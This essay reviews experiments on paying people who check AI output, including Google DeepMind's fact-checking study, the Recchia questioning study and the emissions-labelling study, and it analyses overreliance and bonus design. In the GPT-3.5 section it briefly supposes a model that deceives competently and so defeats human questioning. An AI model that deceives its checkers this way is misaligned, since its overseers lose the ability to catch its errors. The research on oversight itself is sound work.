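Speed affects whether a targeted bonus is worth using. Multiplying the published accuracy by the number of images finished gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. By this measure the fixed bonus did better than the targeted one, although the targeted one had higher accuracy. These differences in correct answers may be due to chance. An employer who needs as many correct labels as possible in five minutes would have no reason to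 prefer the targeted bonus, but one who needs each label to be right might still want to test it.

Targeting may become more useful as AI systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a person who checks an AI's work and whose chance of catching errors depends on her effort. If she earns 6p for a right answer and a careful check catches every error, checking is worth 1.2p when the AI is wrong 20% of the time but only 0.12p when it is wrong 2% of the time. If the effort of checking is worth 0.6p to her, the employer would have to pay 30p for every right answer in the second case, even though almost all of them would have been right anyway. Bastani and Cachon described this problem in 2025. A bonus limited to doubtful items would cost less, but it depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, because the employer would offer no bonus for checking wrong answers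 that the AI gave with high confidence.

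## Accuracy bonuses for raters who check AI-written facts

An employer can also use an AI's confidence to decide which items people check. In an October 2025 study, researchers at Google DeepMind let an AI fact-checker judge the sentences it was confident about and gave people the rest. They tested nine ways of showing those people the AI's work, and whether a bonus for accuracy improved their ratings.

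The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For example, an explanation of why some lakes are green might typically include a sentence about how phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Raters could search the web, and a sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already judged all 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated their majority judgement as the right answer.

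The AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted results, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the final one, and its confidence was the share of remaining results that agreed with it. If 20 of 33 results were "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

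The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, 15% of the total. It was right about 60% of the time on these, while unaided people were right 67% of the time. The AI did better than people on the sentences it was most confident about. Using a majority vote of unaided raters for the 280 sentences and the AI for the rest therefore gave 89.3% accuracy on the whole set, more than the AI achieved alone. The researchers picked the cut-off using the same sentences, so it may not work as well on new ones.

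### Evidence with and without a verdict

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for supervising advanced AI, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. The fact-checking study measured how much this depends on what raters see. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, were recruited through the online platform Prolific and paid by the hour. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows three groups' results on the 280 sentences.

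| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence gained less when the AI was right but weren't hurt when it was wrong. They could judge the quotations for themselves, and some of that evidence may have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

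Another group read two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This prevented overreliance, but these raters did no better than unaided ones even when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But nine forms of help were compared. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear by chance about 19% of the time. Overreliance on the AI is much better supported. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters (p < 0.001).

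### What the bonus changed

The researchers offered a bonus to three more groups: one without help, one with search results and evidence, and one with evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right would receive an extra hour's pay.

The bonus did not significantly raise any group's overall accuracy. Unaided raters got 68.9% of the 280 sentences right with the bonus and 67.3% without it (p = 0.30). Raters with search results and evidence got 72.4% right with the bonus and 73.3% without it, and those who also saw the reasoning and verdict did slightly worse with the bonus too. A modest benefit is still possible, since the reported standard error for unaided raters implies a 95% interval from roughly a 3 percentage point loss to an 8 point gain.

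The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049) on the sentences the AI got wrong, which people also found harder. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, so they can't have improved by resisting its bad advice.

Accuracy can rise on the harder sentences and barely change overall. The harder sentences make up about 40% of the 280, so a gain of 5.7 points on them adds only 2.3 points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which implies that accuracy on the other 60% fell by about 1 point, from 71.3% to roughly 70%. This small drop is probably noise. An extra search may have helped raters more on difficult claims than on easy ones, as Camerer and Hogarth's framework would suggest.

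But the p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence for that explanation. The researchers report at least four tests of whether the bonus changed accuracy, and if it had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 18% of the time. The interval for the gain runs from almost nothing to about 14 points. The explanation also requires the bonus to have a larger effect on the harder sentences than on the easier ones, and the researchers don't report a test of that. It would be reasonable to test the idea again with more raters, but not to count on a 6-point improvement.

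The bonus did not reduce overreliance. Among raters who could earn it, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse on sentences the AI got wrong than those without help (p < 0.001). The published estimates imply that seeing the verdict cut the odds of a right answer on these sentences by just over half without a bonus and by about two-thirds with one. The drop looks larger with the bonus because only unaided raters improved. The combined estimates put the accuracy of raters who saw the verdict at around 45% on these sentences, almost exactly the same with and without the bonus.

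In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay reduced overreliance by 0.93 (probably in log-odds). The corresponding change among the fact-checkers was about zero, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.35 to 0.35, so a benefit as large as in the maze study is unlikely. The two studies measured overreliance differently, but a fact-checker who misjudges a sentence after seeing the AI's wrong verdict has usually agreed with that verdict.

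The tasks could explain the difference. A rater can't check a well-organised argument with quotations and links as conclusively as a path through a maze, and if she already finds the argument convincing, a bonus gives her little reason to look further. The payments also differed, since every correct maze earned money but one more correct rating earned nothing unless it lifted the rater over the 80% mark.

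The researchers ran the unaided bonus group alongside the groups on hourly pay, but ran the two assisted bonus groups a week later. They note that raters' performance may vary with the time of day or week. Only the comparison between the two unaided groups avoids this problem. The researchers conclude that the bonus reduced the value of AI help, because evidence improved accuracy by 6 points without a bonus and 3.5 points with one. That difference could easily be due to chance, even ignoring the delay.

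The study doesn't show whether clearer instructions would have helped. Every group went through the same basic tutorial, which explained why fact-checking matters and told people to put quality before quantity. They had to answer every question in a comprehension quiz correctly before starting. Groups that saw the AI's work also read warnings that the AI could be wrong. These raters still relied too heavily on its verdicts, but no group saw the AI's work without the warnings, so we can't tell whether the warnings reduced this reliance. The tutorial may also have persuaded people to try hard without a bonus, leaving less for the bonus to improve.

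### An 80% pass mark

The bonus rule may be part of the problem. An unaided rater who was right 67% of the time had to do much better than usual, or get lucky, to reach 80%, and luck matters more when there are fewer ratings. The next table gives the chance of earning the bonus for raters of different accuracy. The researchers did not publish these figures. They come from the binomial distribution, assuming that every sentence is equally hard and that a rater's mistakes are independent.

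| Ratings completed | Right answers needed | Rater who is right 67% of the time | 75% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 36% | 53% | 78% |
| 10 | 8 | 31% | 53% | 82% |
| 14 | 12 | 11% | 28% | 65% |
| 15 | 12 | 22% | 46% | 82% |
| 25 | 20 | 12% | 38% | 84% |

A typical rater would therefore be three times as likely to earn the bonus by stopping after six ratings as by completing 25, though a very accurate rater would do slightly better by carrying on. The chance of earning the bonus also depends arbitrarily on the exact number of ratings. Raters need 12 right answers whether they complete 14 ratings or 15, so the 15th rating doubles a typical rater's chance.

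The 67% accuracy rate is for the 280 hardest sentences, but raters worked on all 611 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, so they were probably somewhat more accurate overall. At 70% accuracy, a rater has a 42% chance of a bonus with six ratings and a 19% chance with 25, so stopping early still improves the chance of a bonus.

Raters probably couldn't leave after six ratings and still collect full payment, because each session lasted an hour and they were supposed to spend the time after the tutorial on the task. But they could slow down, and the instructions encouraged them to spend more time on fewer sentences. People in the original ten groups averaged 14 ratings an hour. A rater who finished only six might have been trying to improve their chance of a bonus or following the instructions.

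Raters could also skip sentences they didn't feel able to judge, although the researchers asked them to avoid it. Skipping difficult sentences would improve a rater's chance of a bonus and raise her measured accuracy without making her any better at checking facts.

A bonus for reaching a pass mark gives raters the most reason to improve when they are already close to it. Over 25 ratings, improving from 75% to 80% accuracy raises the chance of a bonus from 38% to 62%. Improving from 90% to 95% raises it from 97% to nearly 100%. Improving from 50% to 55% raises it only from 0.2% to 0.9%, so the least accurate raters have almost no financial reason to try to improve.

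Checking more of each person's work only partly solves this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled a company that pays annotators, people who label training data, after inspecting n of their labels. The annotators dislike both effort and risk, and choose how carefully to work once they know the payment rule. As n grows, the test becomes more precise, so annotators can safely reduce their effort until they are only just above the pass mark. The company's shortfall, compared with being able to observe quality directly, shrinks in proportion to

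1/√(n log n) with a pass-or-fail bonus, and 1/n with pay proportional to the share of checks passed.

Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 42% with a pass mark. These figures are based on rates for large numbers of checks, and they come from a mathematical model, not from observations of raters.

Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that the pass mark may matter less than the theory implies. Ho and colleagues found that on tasks where bonuses improved quality, the size of the improvement depended little on the pass mark. This may not hold for fact-checking, because fact-checkers can't tell from their own ratings how many are right, whereas proofreaders can count the errors they have found.

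A bonus can also have less effect when base pay is higher. UCLA Anderson Review, a business-school magazine, describes an experiment in which online workers looked for 10 typing errors in a text. Raising the bonus from 10 cents to $1 increased the share of workers who qualified from 21% to 36% when base pay was low, but only from 34% to 37% when base pay was $1. The fact-checkers' hourly pay may also have reduced the effect of their bonus, though the fact-checking study didn't vary that pay.

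### Paying for accuracy without all the answers

Google DeepMind could calculate who deserved a bonus because trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence. A company that needs raters wouldn't have all those answers, so it would have to hide some questions with known answers among the others and base pay on those. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred of these questions, because annotators can more easily exploit a system with very few. The questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work.

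Liu, Cai and colleagues tested hidden check questions with 90 annotators on Prolific, who chose the better of two AI responses. Annotators who answered every hidden question correctly were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the one between annotators who passed and failed obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. This suggests that well-disguised questions better identify careful annotators, but not that a bonus based on them makes annotators more careful.

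Their method for finding clear questions selects the items on which an AI model is most certain. This could backfire if raters see a verdict from a different AI. If that AI is also right on nearly all of these items, a rater who accepts every verdict will pass the test and earn the bonus, so the payment would reward overreliance. To prevent this, the company would need to include questions that the assisting AI gets wrong, which are harder to find and require people to establish the right answer.

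### Raters with more practice

In the Google DeepMind study, unaided raters' accuracy rose much more between rounds than it did with the bonus. They judged 75.1% of all the sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in the last, after people in the same pool had gained practice. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided accuracy was 67.3% in the round used for the bonus comparison and 74.1% in the last round.

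The researchers attribute the rise in accuracy to practice, which is plausible because fact-checking involves skills such as choosing search terms and recognising reliable websites. But they did not randomly assign how much experience people gained. Those who found the work difficult may have been less likely to return, which would raise average accuracy even if nobody improved.

By the last round, AI help no longer improved accuracy. Showing raters search results and evidence had no significant effect (p = 0.65). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, 4.1 percentage points below unaided raters (p = 0.004). Less experienced raters have more to gain from following an AI that is right 60% of the time. As raters become more accurate, following it leads them to get more answers wrong that they would have got right alone.

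The study's best overall result came from another round, in which 264 people rated sentences with the help of search results and evidence. Individually, they got 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, and taking the majority of several people's answers raised this to 84.5%. That is a much larger improvement than the bonus produced, although a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most raters share. Combining these majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of this difference, because they had opened the round to everyone who had taken part before.

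## Rewarding people for questioning a chatbot well

People who use a chatbot can question it before deciding whether to believe it, unlike Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could read what an AI had written but not ask it anything. An employer might want to pay people for questioning a chatbot well. Recchia and colleagues tested such a payment in 2025 with 192 people recruited through Prolific.

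Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and gave new probabilities. A button let them put the original question to the model directly, but they were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it the same questions beforehand, it had got exactly three of each person's four right.

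The researchers told a random half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of the £18.16 that everyone received. The researchers would later show GPT-3.5 each person's conversations, tell it to imitate that way of questioning, and test it on 72 similar questions. Anyone whose conversations raised the model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points would earn the bonus. Half of the participants, also chosen at random, could read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before asking questions.

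### More errors introduced than fixed

Knowing about the bonus did not significantly affect accuracy or how much people trusted the model's answer, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With about 96 people in each half, each answering four questions, a true gain of 8 or 9 points would have reached significance only about four times in five.

Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the model scored 75% on its own (p = 0.007), so people would probably have done slightly better by copying its answers. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong. People answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly but, judging by their 71% overall accuracy, got about 100 of the other 576 wrong.

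Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people overcame the model's error. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both. In the other 12, questioning seems not to have helped. Some of these people learned nothing useful, and a few apparently entered the opposite of what they meant. Participants therefore overcame about one in five of the model's errors through skilful questioning.

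People who read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the arguments had no significant effect overall. They did help on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The arguments also made people's probability estimates less accurate. Recchia and colleagues used the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. It averaged 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. People without the arguments probably did better because they trusted the model more, and it was usually right. Suppose one person always puts 80% on the model's answer and another always puts 60%. If the model is right 75% of the time, their average squared errors are 0.19 and 0.21, so the more trusting person does better. If it is right only half the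 time, the errors are 0.34 and 0.26, and the more cautious person does better.

### What the £6 rewarded

The £6 didn't depend on whether a person's answers were right, so it was not an accuracy incentive. Someone could get all four questions wrong and still win it if her conversations happened to make a useful example. Participants couldn't find out which kinds of conversation would help the model, and they would learn the result only in "the next month or two".

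The target was also very hard to reach. GPT-3.5 already got 75% of the 72 test questions right, and a winning conversation had to raise that to 85%. None did. The best result, 84.9%, came from a participant whose conversations were unusually long. Recchia and colleagues think these conversations worked mainly because they gave the model more steps in which to correct itself, not because the questions were especially clever. If careful questioning had raised a participant's chance of winning from 1% to 2%, it would have added 6p to her expected earnings for about half an hour's work. But participants didn't know how poor the odds were, so some may have tried harder than the bonus justified.

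People who didn't know about the £6 also had a reason to do well. The researchers told both groups that successful participants would join a pool of "super-contributors", whom they hoped to invite to more exclusive studies. They also urged everyone to be careful, and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. Those people might have improved the most with a bonus.

Recchia and colleagues chose a bonus with a threshold because such schemes had worked on other tasks. The fact-checkers' bonus also had a threshold, but they could reach it by rating sentences correctly.

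### Advice on asking questions

The instructions went beyond clarifying the task and taught participants how to question the model. They suggested asking about specific facts, asking the model to explain its answer, and turning each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question. Participants could also reset the conversation, which cleared the model's memory, and then check whether it repeated its earlier claims. Because everyone received these instructions, the experiment can't show whether the training helped. It may have exposed some of the contradictions or led people to doubt correct answers.

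The advice came from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team suspected that these techniques were part of the reason. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot about a factual question were less likely to answer it correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning did harm. But people could have beaten the chatbot simply by answering what they knew and accepting its answer to everything else, which would be little help with a subject they knew nothing about, such as Lojban.

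A reliable model can also give wrong answers when people question it poorly. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement with help from one of two chatbots. They examined more than 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that GPT-4o, the stronger model, always got right by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In 69%, the person's first substantive message was not a close copy of the question, and people often left out information the model needed. Telling people to include the whole question might prevent many of these errors, but no group received that instruction. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which probably made omissions more common. The button in the GPT-3.5 experiment prevented such omissions.

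Recchia and colleagues used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which limits how far their results apply to questioning newer models. Most of the successes against its errors depended on inconsistent answers or on facts that contradicted it. They warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently. The £6 bonus might also be even harder to earn with a newer model that already reasons at length before it answers, since longer reasoning seems to have produced the best score. But the bonus would be a poor test of paying for accuracy with any model, because it didn't depend on whether people's answers were right.

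### Paying for the answer instead

Chang and colleagues tried a simpler payment while preparing their main study. In one pilot, 100 people received $5 with no bonus. In another, 60 people received $5 plus a bonus of 10 cents for each right answer, up to $1.30. They compared the two pilots on three sets of mathematics questions, with three models and three ways of answering: alone, with the chatbot after a first attempt, or with the chatbot from the start. Accuracy was higher in the bonus pilot in 19 of the 27 comparisons, and about 3 percentage points higher overall. Conversations in the bonus pilot were also slightly longer.

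If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The real evidence is weaker because each person contributed to several comparisons, and some comparisons involved only about ten people from the bonus pilot. More importantly, the researchers ran the pilots one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them. They worried that a bonus would tempt people to search for answers, so they also made participants in the bonus pilot promise repeatedly not to use outside tools. A third of the comparisons concerned people working alone, so the 3 points don't measure how well people questioned the chatbot.

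In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered far more money, but again did not randomise who was offered it. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions with answers from GPT-4, which were right 75% of the time, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. The first 67 people earned $17.50 per question whether or not they answered correctly. The other 39 could earn a further $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions.

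Among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, accuracy was 74% with and without the bonus. Among those who also saw AI-written suggestions for their research, it was 75% with the bonus and 72% without it. The researchers also changed the instructions between the two rounds, for instance by explicitly allowing more than 20 minutes, so even that small difference may not come from the bonus. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer could expect about $500 in bonuses without doing any research, while raising their accuracy by 10 points would add only about $68.

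People became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they did their research, even with $15 at stake. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of its claims made people trust its conclusion more. People who make this mistake can end up further from the truth even if they work hard for a bonus.

In other experiments on supervising AI, everyone is offered the same payment for accuracy, so the results can't show what the payment achieves. Chang and colleagues paid the 10-cent bonus to all 650 people in their main study. Recchia and colleagues note that few researchers had tested whether tying pay to the quality of answers helps, although earlier studies had done it, including a 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in which people judged short debates. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared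 advice from a newer model, GPT-5, with advice from people. Its four groups differed in who gave the advice and how reliable the adviser was at first, but not in pay.

### Randomised payments in 2026

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did randomise pay. In three experiments with 2,508 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some participants had access to answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had recorded these answers in advance, and they were almost always wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying they didn't know. The first figure in each cell of the table is for flat pay and the second is for this accuracy incentive.

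| Experiment | Right, with AI | Right, without AI | "Don't know", with AI | "Don't know", without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 10% → 17% | 28% → 33% | 1% → 2% | 17% → 21% |
| Reminder at every question | 11% → 16% | 28% → 27% | 2% → 8% | 32% → 41% |
| Reminder, and AI answer shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 27% → 27% | 1% → 7% | 35% → 39% |

The incentive raised accuracy among people with AI advice by a statistically significant 5 to 7 points in all three experiments. In the first two, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and those with money at stake asked for it less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4, and 4.5 instead of 5.3). In the third, everyone saw the AI's answers, so the incentive must have led people to reject more of them. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere. But if the incentive had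 mainly caused more searching, people without AI should have improved in all three experiments, and they improved only in the first.

Most people still followed the AI and lost money. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone with at least a 50% chance of being right. In the third experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake were right on 14% of questions and wrong on about 79%, which works out at an average loss of 6.5 cents a question. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time. They may not have realised how bad their odds were, because AI advice made people much more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence on flat pay was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

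Because the advice was almost always wrong, these experiments can't show whether an incentive also makes people reject good advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave secretly set up an AI assistant to be right on some questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and wrong on others. One group earned 20 cents for each right answer and found out immediately whether each answer was correct, while a comparison group had neither the payment nor the feedback.

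With both pay and feedback, people's accuracy rose from 31% to 46% when the AI was wrong and from 69% to 81% when it was right, so they had not simply become more suspicious of it. But accuracy also rose from 42% to 64% on a question without AI help. That gain is about twice what pay alone produced in the pooled experiments on this test, so the feedback probably contributed to it.

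## Correcting labels that an AI has proposed

Many people who review AI output only approve or reject entries that the AI proposes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 US residents do this online and tested whether a bonus or two other changes to the task affected how well they did it.

The annotators checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the annotators decided whether it was correct. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 from elsewhere in its value chain, such as business travel. The researchers wrote the entries themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right values.

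Each annotator checked ten entries. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven, because they used the first three to test first impressions. Four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected every entry would have scored 57%. The annotators averaged about 67%.

The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one version of each of three conditions, which made eight groups.

| What varied | Entries rejected | Accuracy |
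|---|---|---|
| Whether people who rejected an entry had to type the right value | Fewer when they had to type it | 68% with typing, 66% without |
| Whether the first three entries were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus | Very slightly more with the bonus | No meaningful difference |

### Having to supply the right number

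When people must type a value to reject an entry, rejecting it takes more work than accepting it. As Beck and colleagues predicted, people who had to type rejected fewer entries and accepted more of the wrong ones. They were still more accurate overall than the group that didn't have to type (p = 0.028), because they also rejected fewer correct entries. The paper's abstract presents the drop in rejections and the rise in wrong acceptances as a harm, so a reader could easily assume that accuracy fell.

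The second effect must have been considerably larger than the first. With four wrong entries and three right ones, the change in accuracy is

(3 × fall in right entries rejected − 4 × rise in wrong entries accepted) / 7.

If people accepted 2 percentage points more of the wrong entries, a 2-point gain in accuracy means they rejected about 7 points fewer of the right ones. Reluctance to type doesn't explain this well alone, because if it had reduced rejections of right and wrong entries equally, accuracy would have fallen slightly. Perhaps people who had to find the right value sometimes discovered that the AI had already given it. They may also have been most reluctant to type when they were unsure, and many of their doubts may have been mistaken.

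The typing requirement may not have improved accuracy. The gain disappeared in a regression that adjusted for annotators' characteristics and the time they spent, although the fall in rejections remained. However, the requirement could have changed how long people took, so adjusting for time may have hidden part of its effect. The safest conclusion is that the requirement reduced rejections without reducing overall accuracy.

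Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's entries and another correct those the first group rejects. The first group would no longer have a reason to avoid rejecting entries, since others would correct them, but it might then reject more correct ones. The accuracy score measures only whether people judged the AI's entry correctly, not whether the value they typed was right, so it can't show which arrangement would produce the better final dataset.

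### A bonus for the top tenth

Beck and colleagues told half of the annotators, just before they started, that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy, the number of entries rejected or either kind of mistake.

This null result is more informative than the one for Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, which did not rule out a gain of 8 points. About 1,400 people worked under each payment rule. Judging by the p-value for the typing requirement, the study would probably have detected a gain of 2 or 3 points.

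The incentive was weak, however. The bonus averaged 7.5p per eligible annotator, or about 4% of the base payment. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Checking carefully may also not have been enough to win it. Most people misjudged two of the tables, which required understanding the reporting rules. Someone who got only these two wrong would have scored five out of seven. Based on the published accuracy figures, about one in five annotators should have scored six or seven, so a score of five would have fallen outside the top tenth.

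More effort may not have helped much either. The correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy was below 0.04. Ho and colleagues recommend an inexpensive test, which is to check whether slower workers do better work. By that test, an employer would have had little reason to offer a bonus for this task. However, slower annotators were more accurate in the regression, which adjusted for other differences between people. They caught more wrong entries but also rejected more right ones.

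### Scepticism about AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views rejected more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

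But they measured attitudes without changing them, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate. Scepticism was also unusually useful here because most of the seven scored entries were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong entries but rejects 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 15%. On these entries, the sceptic would score 75% on average and the enthusiast 71%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptic would still score 75%, but the enthusiast would score 84%.

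An employer who hired sceptics because of this experiment could therefore end up with worse data. Annotators who first saw three wrong entries also judged the next seven about as well as those who first saw three correct ones, which suggests that a short demonstration won't easily change how much people trust an AI.

### Earlier experiments with paid labelling

Researchers tested ways to pay online labellers long before AI systems proposed the labels. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared financial and social ways of motivating workers to analyse online content. Most had weak effects, but accuracy improved when the researchers offered money and asked workers to think about how other workers would respond.

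Ho and colleagues count fourteen schemes in that experiment, four of which tied pay to performance. Of those four, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others changed performance significantly. Ho and colleagues point out that the bonus was 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents, and may not have been worth any extra work.

Their own proofreading experiments support this explanation. They offered bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents or $1 on a base payment of 50 cents. The 5-cent bonus made no difference, but across the whole range each extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more errors. The gains diminished as the bonus grew, which may explain why a 2013 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues found no effect of bonus size. That experiment compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times the base, and every group was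 offered a bonus.

Ho and colleagues also found that an unconditional extra dollar helped proofreaders as much as a bonus they had to earn. They suggest that workers try harder to avoid rejection when they have more money to lose. But the bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. It cost about 36 cents per additional error found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional payment.

Averages can also hide differences between workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites research by Yin and Chen in which money improved the work of moderately engaged people but not of those who were very engaged or hardly engaged. Some of Beck and colleagues' annotators sent messages saying how much they cared about the task, and annotators often spent longer on each screen than the researchers had expected. If most annotators were already doing their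 best, even a much larger bonus might have changed little.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Rewarding annotators for matching each other works best when the right answer is the easiest one to agree on. An AI's suggestion can become the easiest answer even if it is wrong, because accepting it is an obvious way for annotators to match their colleagues when they can't discuss the entry.

Agreement is a popular measure of label quality because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If each annotator independently has a chance a of judging an entry correctly, two of them will agree with probability

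a² + (1 − a)².

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the formula gives the same result for an accuracy of 20% as for 80%. The next table shows the rate of agreement it gives for the accuracy that Beck and colleagues report for different entries, and how often a majority of eleven annotators would be right. Both columns assume that people make mistakes independently.

| Entry | Judged correctly | Two annotators agree | Majority of eleven is right |
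|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: misspelt or invented number | 82% | 70% | 99% |
| Wrong: number for another year or scope | 77% | 65% | 98% |
| Wrong: number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% | 57% | 9% |
| Right: a BlackBerry figure that looks wrong | 21% | 67% | 1% |

Annotators would agree slightly more often about the BlackBerry figure than about numbers from the wrong year or scope, although they were far less accurate on it. A manager who looked only at agreement would have no reason to worry about the BlackBerry figure.

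AI suggestions can make this problem worse. If two annotators work without a suggestion, one might read the wrong row of a table while the other mistypes a number, and the manager would see that their answers differ and check again. If both accept the same wrong suggestion, their answers match and the manager has no reason to check. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2010 which found that errors were more systematic when people corrected proposed labels than when they labelled everything themselves. They warn that studies of such workflows that used agreement to measure data quality may have overestimated it.

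The way pay is described can also change agreement among workers. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), 1,135 workers labelled emotions after reading different descriptions of how they could earn money. On easy items, the description made no significant difference to agreement or correctness. On difficult items, it strongly affected agreement, which was lowest among workers who read only an appeal to their honesty. Higher agreement on difficult items could mean that workers thought harder, but they could also have been choosing the labels they expected others to choose.

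A better-designed bonus can reward people for disagreeing with the expected answer. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested one called the peer truth serum and reports that it increased accuracy by up to 80%. This type of bonus usually pays for matching another worker's answer, and pays more when few people were expected to give that answer. Suppose everyone expects 80% of annotators to accept an entry, but one annotator notices a mistake and thinks 40% of the others will notice it too. If every match earns 10p, she can expect 4p for rejecting the entry and 6p for accepting it, so she loses money by being honest. If the bonus instead divides the 10p by the share of people expected to give each answer, a match on "reject" earns 50p and a match on "accept" earns 12.5p, so she can expect 20p for rejecting and 7.5p for accepting.

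The bonus would still fail when almost nobody notices a mistake. If she thought only 10% of the others would see it, rejecting the label would be worth 5p and accepting it about 11p.

### Rewriting the guidelines

Everyone in the emissions experiment went through a tutorial with two worked examples, and the reporting rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. People still caught only 31% of the entries that broke those rules. Stating the rules clearly was evidently not enough, but because everyone saw them, the experiment can't show how much they helped.

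Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, did vary the instructions. They gave 120 Mechanical Turk workers the same task, extracting information from a picture and entering it in a required form. One version of the instructions broke seven common pieces of advice for writing instructions. Each of the other seven versions followed one piece of advice, such as using bullet points or giving examples, and broke the other six.

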